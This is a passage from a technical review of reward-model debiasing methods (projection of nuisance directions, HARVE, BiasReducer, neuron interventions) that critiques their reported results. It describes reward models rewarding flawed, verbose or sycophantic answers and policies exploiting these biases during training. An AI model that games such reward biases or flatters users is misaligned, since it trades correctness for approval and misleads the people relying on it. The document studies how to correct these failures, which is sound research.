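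On GSM8K, mean accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The average over the other four models didn't change, so the whole gain comes from DeBERTa. Those four already had almost no correlation with length on these problems (between −0.024 and 0.030), so there was little to correct. The DeBERTa result is still encouraging, because correctness on GSM8K doesn't depend on a judge's taste.

On AlpacaEval, four models improved, three of them by less than two points. The projection averaged 51.1%, against 49.7% for the comparison method, which adjusts scores for length alone. The paper reports all four gains as highly significant, based on AlpacaEval's standard errors. Those errors must be below half a point for the smaller gains, whereas 512 win-or-lose verdicts would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. A smaller error is reasonable because the judge gives probabilities instead of verdicts, and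 the two scores may often rank the same response first. Still, with the 2.2-point error, only DeBERTa's gain would be clearly distinguishable from chance, and AllenAI-Llama-8B's loss would be borderline.

The model with that loss, AllenAI-Llama-8B, is also the one that overcorrection had visibly damaged and that gained 19 points on the verbose maths answers. On AlpacaEval, the correction moved the correlation with length from slightly negative to almost zero, as intended, but the chosen responses got worse. A mild preference for brevity may have been useful with these candidates, because a model with one billion parameters may well ramble in its longest responses, which would make length a sign of poor quality among them. The new direction was also built from natural responses that differ in content as well as length, so removing it may have removed something of value. The published numbers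 don't distinguish between these two explanations.

In a later paper, Lamparth and colleagues, an overlapping team, count this among the cases where a published correction lowered quality. They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of responses can rule out such a failure. Their proof constructs four situations that differ only in the starting policy. The original scores, the corrected scores, the features of the responses and their true quality are identical on the test set in all four. Optimising against the corrected score raises quality in the first situation, raises quality but also shifts some other unwanted feature in the second, shifts such a feature without raising quality in the third, and lowers quality in the fourth.

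AllenAI-Llama-8B had passed the non-inferiority test on RewardBench 2, so the gap between the two kinds of evaluation exists in practice. Lamparth and colleagues recommend trying a correction with at least two starting policies from different families and tracking features other than the target, such as confidence and sycophancy. The best-of-64 tests used one policy and tracked only length.

### Hedging

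Removing a single direction also works for factors other than length. Reward models tend to give lower scores to answers that express doubt. Fein and colleagues tested this with four sets of questions: GSM8K-MC (a multiple-choice version of GSM8K), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with tempting wrong answers) and BigBench (a broad mixture of tasks).

A reward model should score a correct answer that admits some uncertainty above a wrong answer stated with confidence. Skywork-Llama-8B, the most accurate of the five models on RewardBench 2, did so on only 26.5% of GSM8K-MC questions. Removing a hedging direction raised this to 68.1%. The rate rose in all twenty combinations of model and question set, but DeBERTa reached only 46% to 51%, which is about chance.

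To check whether the edited models favor hedging regardless of whether it is appropriate, the researchers compared scores for the plain and hedged versions of an answer, separating the questions that the reward model gets right from those it gets wrong. Before the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the plain version higher in 98% of cases when it was right and 94% when it was wrong, averaged over the four sets. After the edit, the figures were 65% and 39%. Hedging therefore lowered the original score almost regardless of whether the model was right, but lowers the edited score mainly when the model is right. The size of this difference varies across the sets, with post-edit figures of 60% and 51% on GSM8K-MC and 74% and 23% on PlausibleQA.

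The effect also appears outside multiple-choice questions, on RewardBench 2. The researchers collected 257 cases in which the correction changed which response scored higher. GPT-5.1 rated how much uncertainty each response expressed, from 1 to 10, without being told which one was newly preferred. The newly preferred responses averaged 3.29 and the previously preferred ones 2.40. The higher average doesn't establish that the new choices are better, and accuracy on the benchmark changed by no more than about half a point for the four newer models.

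The scale of the scores did change. In Skywork-Llama-8B, the average gap by which correct responses outscored incorrect ones on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.22 to 5.23, while accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.3%. Fein and colleagues see the narrower gaps as consistent with removing spurious inflation, since the corrections mostly pull extreme scores towards the middle. But removing a useless direction would also cause some narrowing.

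In policy training, shrinking all differences by this factor would have the same effect as making the divergence penalty β almost four times as large. A developer might then credit the correction for a less verbose or more cautious policy, when the policy had only moved less from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues suggest publishing the standard deviation of the scores before and after any correction, which would reveal the shrinkage.

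### The position of the correct option

Reward models also respond to an answer's position in a list of options. The contrasting pairs for this factor can be made without a rewriter, by moving the correct answer to a different place among the options and changing nothing else. The pairs therefore have none of the artefacts that come with lengthening a text.

In the multiple-choice test, the researchers put the correct option at A, B, C and D in turn and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions, which would be zero for an unbiased model. On GSM8K-MC, DeBERTa's was 27.7 percentage points, and removing the position directions cut it to 4.3. Position takes more than one direction because there are four places to distinguish. The newer models started with smaller deviations and improved much less. The deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI-Llama-8B, from 7.8 to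 6.4 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, and from 17.2 to 16.0 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, while Skywork-Llama-8B did not improve.

A second test lists the options in a sentence and compares accuracy when the correct one comes first with accuracy when it comes last. DeBERTa strongly favours the last option, while the others lean towards the first. Removing the direction reduced the gap on GSM8K from 37.2 points to 8.7 for DeBERTa, but only from 24.3 to 19.1 for Skywork-Llama-8B. The gap grew significantly in two cases, from 3.3 to 5.5 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU and from 2.2 to 3.3 for AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA.

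Position therefore counts as a removable factor mainly because of results from one old model. In the newer models, linear removal eliminates only part of the bias, and how much depends on the model and the type of question.

### Stated confidence

For length and hedging, subtracting the full component (α = 1) was the natural choice. Stated confidence is different, because it is useful for a reward model to favour confident answers when they are correct and modest ones when they are incorrect.

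Here the responses declare low, medium or high confidence. The measure is the rank correlation between the confidence level the reward model prefers and whether the answer is correct, so a higher value is better.

| Model | No removal | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
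| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubles the correlation in both Qwen-based models, making Skywork-Qwen-8B the best of the five, but cuts it by more than half in both Llama-based models. Half removal helps AllenAI-Llama-8B and changes Skywork-Llama-8B by only 0.003, well within the margin of error.

Fein and colleagues anticipated something like this. They reasoned that the direction is mostly bias if a model has a crude preference for confident wording, but that it contains information if the preference already tracks the model's actual certainty, in which case removing all of it discards that information. Full removal harmed only the two models that started with the highest correlations. This supports the explanation, though with five models the pattern could have other causes, such as the different base models.

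A developer who used α = 1 by default would have made the two Llama-based models considerably worse while believing that the bias was gone. The developer has to choose the strength for each model using labelled examples, which should be separate from the ones used to report the result. Testing only three strengths is also a coarse search. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation is 0.386 at α = 1 and practically zero at 1.5, so a small error in the strength could change the result considerably.

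### Agreement with the user

The method fails on sycophancy. In the sycophancy test, the user adds a suggested answer to the question. Fein and colleagues first kept only the questions that each reward model answers correctly without a suggestion, so that errors after a wrong suggestion can't be attributed to uncertainty about the answer.

All five models often agreed with a wrong suggestion. The rate was 63.3% for DeBERTa, 58.3% for AllenAI-Llama-8B, 43.1% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 30.8% for Skywork-Llama-8B and 23.7% for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Good training against length bias evidently doesn't also make a model resistant to suggestion.

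For the correction, they contrasted responses that agree with the user's suggestion with responses that give another answer, and removed the resulting direction. They then measured two things. The first is how often the model gives in to a wrong suggestion on questions it would otherwise get right. The second is how often a correct suggestion puts the model right on questions it would otherwise get wrong. The results on GSM8K-MC were:

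| Model | Gives in to a wrong suggestion | Benefits from a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 86.9% → 78.5% | 61.1% → 24.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59.6% → 42.2% | 69.1% → 24.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.2% → 22.3% | 35.3% → 26.9% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51.0% → 46.9% | 50.2% → 29.0% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B had the worst outcome. It lost nearly all the benefit of correct suggestions and agreed with wrong ones more often than before. On the other question sets, the largest reduction in harmful agreement for an 8-billion-parameter model was Skywork-Qwen-8B's on BigBench, from 36.5% to 16.0%, but its helpful agreement there fell from 57.0% to 16.8%. Harmful agreement fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and in all 17, helpful agreement fell by more percentage points.

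Part of this was unavoidable. If the correction had worked perfectly, the suggestion would no longer influence the score, and both columns would be zero because the model would make the same choice as it does without a suggestion. A model that is neutral about agreement gives no weight to a user's suggestion, whether it is right or wrong. Harmful sycophancy is agreement at the expense of correctness, so one can't vary it while holding everything else fixed, as one can vary length by padding a paragraph.

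The results were worse than neutral, though. After the removal, a correct suggestion helped in 25–29% of cases on GSM8K-MC, close to the rate for random guessing among four options. In most models, wrong suggestions still succeeded far more often than that. The edit seems to have disrupted the models' choices more than it made them ignore the user's suggestions. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement lies along the same direction in hidden-state space as signals the model needs. The removal could in principle protect a direction for correctness, as SPLICE does for a task label, but they don't report trying this.

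### How far separability predicts success

Fein and colleagues divide the biases into those with "low complexity", which respond to linear removal (length, hedging and position), and those with "high complexity", which don't (sycophancy and a preference for the style of particular language models). They use iterative nullspace projection as independent evidence for this division. The table gives the range of the AUC across the five models (0.5 is chance).

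| Factor | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedging | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Position | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Model style | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |
| Harmful vs helpful agreement | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |

Hedging fits the theory best. The first classifier detects it well in every model, and one direction accounts for nearly all of the signal. Length fits less well, although it is labeled "low complexity". After one direction is removed, the AUC for length is still 0.770 in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, 0.655 in Skywork-Qwen-8B and 0.608 in DeBERTa. Removing a second direction might improve the correction in these models.

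The table supports the division between simple and complex less well for the other factors. Position in DeBERTa drops from 0.653 to 0.516, and style in AllenAI-Llama-8B drops by a similar amount, from 0.659 to 0.536, yet position counts as simple and style as complex. The paper's distinction between them rests less on geometry than on how much removing position helped DeBERTa.

Separability also doesn't predict how well a removal works. In Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the AUC for position fell from 0.889 to 0.511, as clean a result as any in the table, but the variation in the model's accuracy across positions on GSM8K-MC fell only from 17.2 to 16.0 points. The AUC covers only the most separable of the four positions, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Position may also affect the score through its interaction with the content of the options, which a fixed direction would miss.

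The row for agreement comes from a different kind of test than the others. For length, the classifier distinguishes verbose from concise responses. The corresponding test for sycophancy would distinguish agreeing from disagreeing responses, and the classifier might well pass it. Instead, it had to distinguish agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a correct one, and it mostly couldn't. The low AUC is therefore good evidence that no linear edit can remove only the harmful kind of agreement, but it isn't evidence that agreement in general lacks a direction. The values well below 0.5 are probably noise from the classifier's training. Fein and colleagues interpret them as a sign of redundant encoding, which seems like a lot to infer from them.

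The evidence on style is correlational. For 4,800 responses to everyday user requests, the researchers calculated how probable each text is under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward score. A positive correlation means that the reward model gives higher scores to text typical of that language model. The average size of the correlation is only about 0.1, but texts typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher in all five reward models (correlations of 0.18 to 0.37). Texts typical of the older Llama-2-7B scored lower in all three Skywork models.

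Some of this preference may be justified, since Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a better model than Llama-2-7B and text that resembles its output may be better. The measure doesn't use counterfactual pairs, so it can't separate style from quality. Fein and colleagues argue that a single global correction can't work for style because its sources are nonlinear and vary with the prompt. A fair test would need the same content rewritten in the styles of two language models, but a language model doing the rewriting would leave its own style on both versions.

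## Removing several factors at once

Fein and colleagues removed one factor at a time, but a reward model can favour length, confidence and heavy formatting at once. The directions for these factors overlap, and anyone removing several has to decide which ones to remove from a given model and how strongly.

### HARVE and answers that only look right

HARVE (June 2026) removes up to four directions from the reward head in one step. Liu and colleagues estimate these directions from RewardHackBench, their collection of 1,203 pairs, each containing a good response and a flawed one that looks just as good. Of these pairs, 784 cover law, policy or compliance. For these, two attorneys wrote or revised the good responses, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to introduce a single flaw, and three law students reviewed the results. The legal flaws fall into eight types, such as citing invented court cases,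 leaving out one element of a legal test, or deleting words like "likely" where the law is uncertain. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark, LLMBar, and are used only for testing.

The flawed legal answers have on average 1.01 times as many words as the good ones, so these pairs mostly test factors other than length. Token counts match less closely. Answers with invented or superfluous citations are about 28 to 44 tokens longer, presumably because a case citation breaks into many tokens. The two responses differ in quality on purpose, so the reward model should score the good one higher rather than score both equally.

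The algorithm has five steps:

1. Score the training pairs, and target the three or four kinds of legal flaw on which the reward model does worst.
2. For each kind, keep only the pairs that fool the model, meaning that the flawed response scores higher.
3. Average the hidden-state differences (flawed minus good) over these pairs and scale the result to length 1.
4. Find perpendicular directions that span all the averages.
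5. Subtract α times the head's component in that span, with α chosen on separate development pairs.

Each kind of flaw has about 20 training pairs. On average nine of them fool the model, and some directions rest on only three.

Step 2 matters because the head often penalises a flaw already. InternLM2-20B gets 17 of the 20 training pairs with padded legal jargon right. The cosine between its head and the mean difference over all 20 pairs is −0.50, so removing that direction would remove a useful penalty. Over the three pairs it gets wrong, the cosine is +0.32. Averaged over models and flaws, using only the pairs a model gets wrong raises the cosine from −0.05 to +0.24.

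A pair fools the model exactly when w·δ is positive, so the average δ over the pairs that pass the filter must have a positive cosine with w. This would be true even if the differences were random before filtering. Liu and colleagues interpret the rise as evidence that the filter finds what the model wrongly rewards, but the 967 test pairs provide better evidence.

The table shows how often each model scores the good response higher, before and after the edit. The last column gives accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard, the part of an existing benchmark where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

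| Model | α | Targeted flaws | Other flaws | RM-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.25 | 53.2% → 85.5% | 73.1% → 77.5% | 56.9% → 62.0% |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1.10 | 58.9% → 78.9% | 74.2% → 75.4% | 59.6% → 59.5% |
| GRM-3B | 1.25 | 46.5% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 84.4% | 53.0% → 56.6% |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 1.25 | 75.1% → 92.4% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 69.4% → 70.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.50 | 67.9% → 90.3% | 72.3% → 76.5% | 44.4% → 65.1% |
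| FsfairX-8B | 1.75 | 57.5% → 87.0% | 75.7% → 76.6% | 50.5% → 54.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1.10 | 65.9% → 84.4% | 91.2% → 89.6% | 54.7% → 61.2% |
| InternLM2-20B | 1.60 | 73.2% → 88.4% | 82.8% → 80.9% | 62.7% → 63.8% |

The gains on targeted flaws are large in every model. Liu and colleagues report an average gain of 21.1 points, but the rows in their table average 24.0. They also report an average gain of 2.4 points on RM-Bench-Hard, where the rows average 5.3. Both reported averages understate the gains, so they look like figures from an earlier run. The paper overstates the results on the other flaws, however. It claims that they improve for all eight models, but they fall by 0.4 points for GRM-3B, 1.6 for Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B and 1.9 for InternLM2-20B. The average change is still +1.0.

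For comparison, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the same 157 training pairs mixed with 785 ordinary ones. This raised the targeted results by only 7.4 points on average, but it beat HARVE on the other flaws in five of the eight models. The fine-tuning froze the reward head, the only part HARVE changes, so it isn't a strong baseline.

The most surprising result is for Mistral-7B on RM-Bench-Hard, where an edit built from 37 pairs of legal answers raised accuracy by more than 20 points on chat, code, maths and safety. The directions must therefore include something more general than legal flaws. However, Liu and colleagues considered RM-Bench performance when they chose α, so this isn't a fully independent test. The effect also varied between subjects in some models. In GRM-3B, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on maths.

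### Whether style and specific flaws interact

Liu and colleagues also tried to determine what the removed directions represent. They estimated a style direction by contrasting the longest quarter of the good responses with the shortest quarter, using only examples from flaw types that weren't targets. Each flaw's direction then splits into a part along the style direction and a part perpendicular to it.

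Removing only the style direction lowered the preference rate on targeted flaws by 0.81 points. Removing only the remainders raised it by 5.32 points, and removing the full directions raised it by 16.67. Because the last change far exceeds the sum of the other two, the paper concludes that reward hacking arises from directions that interact.

The numbers don't establish that. Let δ̄ be the mean difference for one kind of flaw, s the style direction and u the unit vector along the remainder, so that δ̄ = (s·δ̄)s + (u·δ̄)u. The three removals lower the flawed response's average lead by

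- α(w·s)(s·δ̄) for style alone
- α(w·u)(u·δ̄) for the remainder alone
- α(w·δ̄) for the full direction

The third amount is exactly the sum of the first two. With a linear head, this relation holds for the average score shifts on the pairs used for the estimate whenever all three removals use the same strength, whether α = 1 or another value.

Preference rates don't add up in this way, because a pair changes the rate only when its order reverses. Suppose the flawed response leads by 1 point in every pair, and style and the remainder each account for half of that lead. At α = 1.2, removing either part alone lowers the lead by 0.6 and reverses no pairs. Removing both lowers it by 1.2 and reverses every pair, so the rate rises from 0% to 100% even though the two parts don't interact. The shifts need not add up exactly on new pairs, but reporting the average shifts alongside the rates would show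 how much of the gap comes from counting reversals.

The style direction is also questionable because it comes from naturally occurring long and short responses rather than rewrites. Removing it may therefore also remove some of the reward for completeness, which would explain why removing style alone lowered InternLM2-1.8B's results by 15.4 points on targeted flaws and 11.2 on others.

It is unclear whether the direction captures more than length. Liu and colleagues argue that it does, since the shift along it within a pair correlates at only 0.20 with the difference in tokens. But the lengths within these pairs differ little, which can itself make the correlation low. For invented citations, where the lengths differ more, the correlations are 0.74 and 0.60 in the two models that had this flaw as a target. For superfluous citations, they range from −0.13 to 0.55.

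### BiasReducer and its labelled coordinates

BiasReducer (September 2026), which shares three authors with HARVE, starts from a list of seven attributes instead of from a model's failures. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Liu and colleagues prepare one edit for each attribute in advance, then choose among the edits for each new dataset.

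The first stage trains a variant of the sparse autoencoder on hidden-state differences between preferred and rejected responses from 53,678 comparisons. Researchers reserve one coordinate for each attribute before training, whereas with an ordinary autoencoder they have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. Two terms in the training loss tie each coordinate to its attribute. For length, the first term trains the coordinate to track the difference in word count between the two natural responses, and to track it more closely than any other coordinate does. The second term uses rewrites to set the direction, so that lengthening a response should raise the coordinate and shortening it should lower the coordinate.

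The second stage builds an edit for each coordinate, using the coordinate's covariance with the hidden state as the direction. At strength 1, the edited score no longer covaries with the coordinate on the training responses. BiasReducer tries twelve strengths between 0.125 and 2 and keeps the one that changes scores most while losing at most two points of accuracy on 13,172 held-out comparisons.

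Since the change in scores is proportional to the strength, this rule picks the largest strength that the accuracy budget allows, rather than the strength at which the bias disappears. An attribute that hardly affects accuracy on ordinary comparisons can receive a strength of 2, which reverses the model's original preference instead of removing it.

The third stage chooses edits for a new dataset without knowing which responses people preferred. For each attribute, it computes how strongly the original scores vary with the coordinate and how much the prepared edit would change the scores. It ranks the attributes on each measure and adds the two ranks. A single-edit version applies only the top edit. The full version works down the list and combines up to four edits, weakening them as needed to keep the total accuracy loss within two points.

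Removing nuisance directions one after another can bring back a factor that was already removed. HARVE avoids this by removing them jointly. Suppose the head is (1, 1, 2), where the third entry is quality, and the two nuisance directions are (1, 0, 0) for length and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for formatting. Removing both at once leaves (0, 0, 2). Removing length first gives (0, 1, 2), but then removing formatting gives (−0.48, 0.36, 2), which penalizes length.

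### How much the edits help

Liu and colleagues tested BiasReducer on five reward models and three benchmarks. The benchmarks are RM-Bench-Hard; JudgeBiasBench, which has seven subsets on superficial qualities such as length and an authoritative tone; and Arena-StyleConflict, which they built from a public collection of human votes. The figures are average accuracies.

| | RM-Bench-Hard | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
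|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.5% | 32.8% | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuning with RRM | 56.8% | 37.6% | 71.6% |
| Fine-tuning on rewrites | 54.5% | 37.0% | 70.5% |
| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7% | 48.5% | 73.0% |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8% | 50.8% | 73.9% |

The full version gains 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points over the original models. Most of the advantage over a single edit comes from the second edit, and further edits sometimes reduce the gain. For InternLM2-7B on Arena-StyleConflict, the gain is 16.3 points with one edit, 7.1 with two, 13.8 with three and 18.9 with four. Overlapping directions could cause such instability.

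The labels on the coordinates are useful. When Liu and colleagues instead trained an ordinary autoencoder and afterwards matched each attribute with the feature that correlated best with it, the gains shrank to 5.0, 7.4 and 1.1 points. The rewrites contribute less to the gains than one might expect. Without the loss term that uses them, rewrites move the coordinate in the right direction only 75% of the time instead of 99%, but the gains are still 6.6, 14.7 and 5.8 points. Dropping the term based on natural responses reduces the gains more overall, to 7.1, 13.7 and 2.8 points.

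Choosing edits separately for each dataset helps on two of the three benchmarks. A fixed edit, the one that did best for each model on the held-out comparisons, gained 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points, while a single edit chosen per dataset gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0. On JudgeBiasBench, the set of up to four edits included the best available one in 30 of 35 cases, compared with an average of 20 if four of the seven were picked at random. The choice needs little data, since 100 pairs per subset gave the same top attribute as the full set in 89% of trials.

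The attributes' names may not fully describe what their coordinates respond to, though. For Skywork's Qwen3-1.7B model, BiasReducer ranks sycophancy first on RM-Bench-Hard, which tests whether style outweighs correctness, and the sycophancy edit raises accuracy there by 4.4 points. The sycophancy coordinate probably responds to more than agreement with the user.

### Tests in which the plainer response always wins

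Liu and colleagues built Arena-StyleConflict from pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, keeping only those where the human voter had chosen the shorter response. Scoring each response by minus its word count would get 100% on this test. RM-Bench-Hard has a similar bias, because the correct response always has the plainer style.

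Such tests are good at revealing a preference for style strong enough to outweigh quality. The original models chose the longer response in about two thirds of the Arena pairs, which is a serious failure. But a higher score after an edit can mean either that the preference is gone or that the model now penalises length.

The results at different strengths suggest that the second possibility is real. For Qwen3-1.7B on Arena-StyleConflict, BiasReducer edits length with a strength of at least 1.5. The gain is 4.0 points at strength 1, where the covariance with length is already zero, and 16.4 points at the selected strength. About three quarters of the gain therefore comes from increasing the strength beyond the point of zero covariance. For InternLM2-7B, the gain likewise rises from 4.3 points at strength 1 to 16.3 at the selected strength.

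For GRM-8B, the single edit at strength 1 would have gained 22.8 points on RM-Bench-Hard and 22.0 on Arena-StyleConflict, compared with 9.2 and 8.4 for the weaker edit BiasReducer used. The budget apparently ruled out the stronger edit because it lost more than two points on ordinary comparisons. An edit can therefore score best on a style-conflict test while making the model worse at ordinary comparisons.

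The accuracy budget only loosely limits overcorrection, because a penalty on length can cause errors on some comparisons while correcting others. A more direct check would measure accuracy on the pairs that Liu and colleagues discarded, in which people preferred the longer response. If accuracy on those pairs stayed about the same while accuracy on Arena-StyleConflict rose, the gain would be hard to explain as a new penalty on length.

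### Selecting responses and training policies

Liu and colleagues also used the edited scores to select responses and train policies, which is a better test because an answer that is too short can lose quality. They used one reward model, Mistral-7B, with two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each response's quality from 1 to 10 and, in a separate prompt, judged whether it was unnecessarily verbose or sycophantic.

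The best-of-N test used the original and edited scores to choose responses from the same candidates. With 256 candidates from Qwen3-4B, the full edit reduced the average length of the chosen response from 265 to 228 words and the share of verbose responses from 65% to 59%, while quality stayed at about 5.0. For Llama, length fell from 267 to 225 words and verbosity from 74% to 62%, while quality went from 4.43 to 4.49. Results were similar with 16 and 64 candidates, so the reduction in length doesn't shrink as selection gets stronger within this range.

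They trained the policy with GRPO, which scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those above the group's average. The table gives results on 100 new prompts after 80 rounds.

| Policy | Score used in training | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
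| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Training on the original score made Qwen3-4B's responses 57 words longer with almost no gain in quality. With the edited score, they grew by 11 words and quality improved more. For Llama, quality improved equally with both scores, but the edited one produced shorter responses. A smaller score scale is unlikely to explain these differences. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of scores within each group, so shrinking all the score differences by the same factor doesn't make the training updates smaller.

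These results are encouraging but limited. Mistral-7B is a favourable case, because its 35.8-point gain on Arena-StyleConflict was the largest that BiasReducer produced. With 100 prompts, the differences in verbosity are a little over two standard errors, and Qwen3-4B's difference in sycophancy is only four responses. The judge's prompt also told it not to reward length or formatting, so the result depends on how well one language model follows that instruction. HARVE has no comparable evidence, because its experiments test only the reward model.

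### Fixing individual neurons

HARVE and BiasReducer change only the reward head. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) instead intervene on single neurons inside the network (individual entries of its internal vectors). They target five features that a program can measure: characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the response's words that also occur in the prompt.

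Using 500 examples from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, they compute the rank correlation between each neuron's activation at the last token and each feature, then select the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations for each feature. When the model scores a new response, they replace those neurons' activations with their median values. Two responses then have the same values in these neurons even if they differ in length or formatting, so the neurons can't contribute to the difference in score. In causal terms, the method holds a mediator fixed and measures the effect that doesn't pass through it.

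The method selects neurons using correlations in natural responses, so some of them may also carry information about quality. Shinoda and colleagues found that most of the selected neurons were in early layers, so later layers may still be able to recover response length from neurons that the method doesn't modify.

The tests used GRM-2B and FsfairX and measured accuracy both when the better response has more of a feature and when it has less. Arena-StyleConflict lacks this two-sided test. For length, accuracy barely changed. FsfairX went from 95.1% to 95.3% when the better response was longer, and from 77.9% to 78.0% when it was shorter. The large gap between the two cases remains, so the method avoided a trade-off on length mainly by having little effect. It replaces about 1,900 of FsfairX's 2.2 million neurons and about 21,000 of GRM-2B's 1.2 million. GRM-2B's accuracy rose from 45.7%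 to 47.6% on RM-Bench-Hard and fell by half a point on the easy part.

Accuracy on a hard set alone can be misleading. One comparison method, which estimates the effect of length by regression and subtracts it, raised FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench-Hard from 49.8% to 80.1%, a bigger gain than HARVE or BiasReducer achieved for any model. But the regression had replaced a preference for long responses with a preference for short ones, so accuracy fell from 88.4% to 59.6% on the easy part, where the better response also has the richer style. Overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%.

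Shinoda and colleagues then used the reward models to label training data. For each of 60,000 prompts, the reward model picked the best and worst of five responses. They trained a policy on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning step. The neuron edit raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM-2B's labels and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX's. For Gemma-2-9B, the gains were 0.4 and 2.4 points, respectively. Labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model gave win rates of 40.6% for Llama and 59.0% for Gemma, about the same as labels from the better of the two edited models (41.9% and 59.2%).

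The policies' responses stayed about as long as before, at 2,201 characters instead of 2,193 for Llama with GRM-2B's labels, so the improvement doesn't come from shorter answers. It may come from removing the other four features, or from small changes in which responses count as best and worst.

### Scores that change when only the wording does

A reward model can also reverse its preference when a response is reworded without changing its meaning. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* searches for such reversals. It starts with a pair that the model ranks correctly, finds the words that most influence the score, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the preference flips. The paper also tests adding a warning phrase after the better response and a reassuring phrase after the worse one.

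The paper compares two corrections based on a sparse autoencoder. *Steering* takes the features that these changes activate most and sets their activations to zero or below. The *learned correction* adds a second score, a weighted sum of all the features, without changing the hidden state. This score is trained to restore the right order in changed pairs and to stay near zero in unchanged ones.

The table shows results for two recent Skywork models on pairs about harmlessness. "Restored" is the share of reversed preferences that the correction changes back. The RewardBench 2 columns give accuracy on ordinary comparisons. Before any correction, this accuracy was 87.0% for the Llama model and 83.0% for the Qwen model.

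| Model and change | Steering: restored | Steering: RewardBench 2 | Learned: restored | Learned: RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, paraphrase | 29.5% | 81.4% | 20.5% | 87.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, added phrases | 25.2% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, paraphrase | 44.0% | 59.6% | 33.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, added phrases | 60.5% | 57.9% | 95.2% | 82.6% |

Steering lowers the Qwen model's performance on ordinary comparisons by more than 20 points. The learned correction barely lowers performance and handles added phrases well, probably because they are similar from one response to the next. Paraphrases are harder to correct. The paper's classifier uses the autoencoder's features to detect when a paraphrase has reversed a preference, with about 95% accuracy in both models, but detecting a reversal from a pair is easier than correcting each response's score separately. On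 questions about factual truth, the learned correction restored more of the paraphrased pairs, 51.7% for Llama and 59.3% for Qwen.

Even the modest figures for paraphrases may overstate how well the correction works. The rewriting stops as soon as the preference flips, so the scores in many pairs are probably almost tied, and almost any change to the scores would reverse some of the flips. A fairer test would paraphrase responses without consulting the reward model and measure how much the scores vary before and after the correction.

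## Retraining on the same pairs, or correcting for length alone

A developer can also add the counterfactual pairs to the comparisons a reward model trains on, instead of editing the finished model. This takes more compute, but it can change every layer of the network, whereas the projection only changes the weights of the reward head. Other methods use no rewrites and adjust the score based on the length of the response.

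### Choosing a label

Every training pair needs a label. For two versions with the same content, the natural label is a tie. With Δ = r_verbose − r_concise, the usual loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is smallest at Δ = 0, and for small Δ it is roughly log 2 + Δ²/8. If the developer trains only the head, Δ for pair i is w·δ_i, so n tied pairs add about

(n/8) wᵀSw

to the loss, apart from a constant. S is the average of δ_iδ_iᵀ, the same matrix whose leading eigenvectors span the nuisance subspace. Tied pairs therefore shrink the head most along the directions that a projection would remove. As with the singular vectors, a bonus on some prompts can't cancel a penalty on others. The ordinary comparisons keep pulling in their own direction, though, so training usually ends in a compromise where some of the effect remains.

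Bad rewrites harm both methods. If the longer version contains an extra fact, training on a tie label makes the reward model give no credit for that fact.

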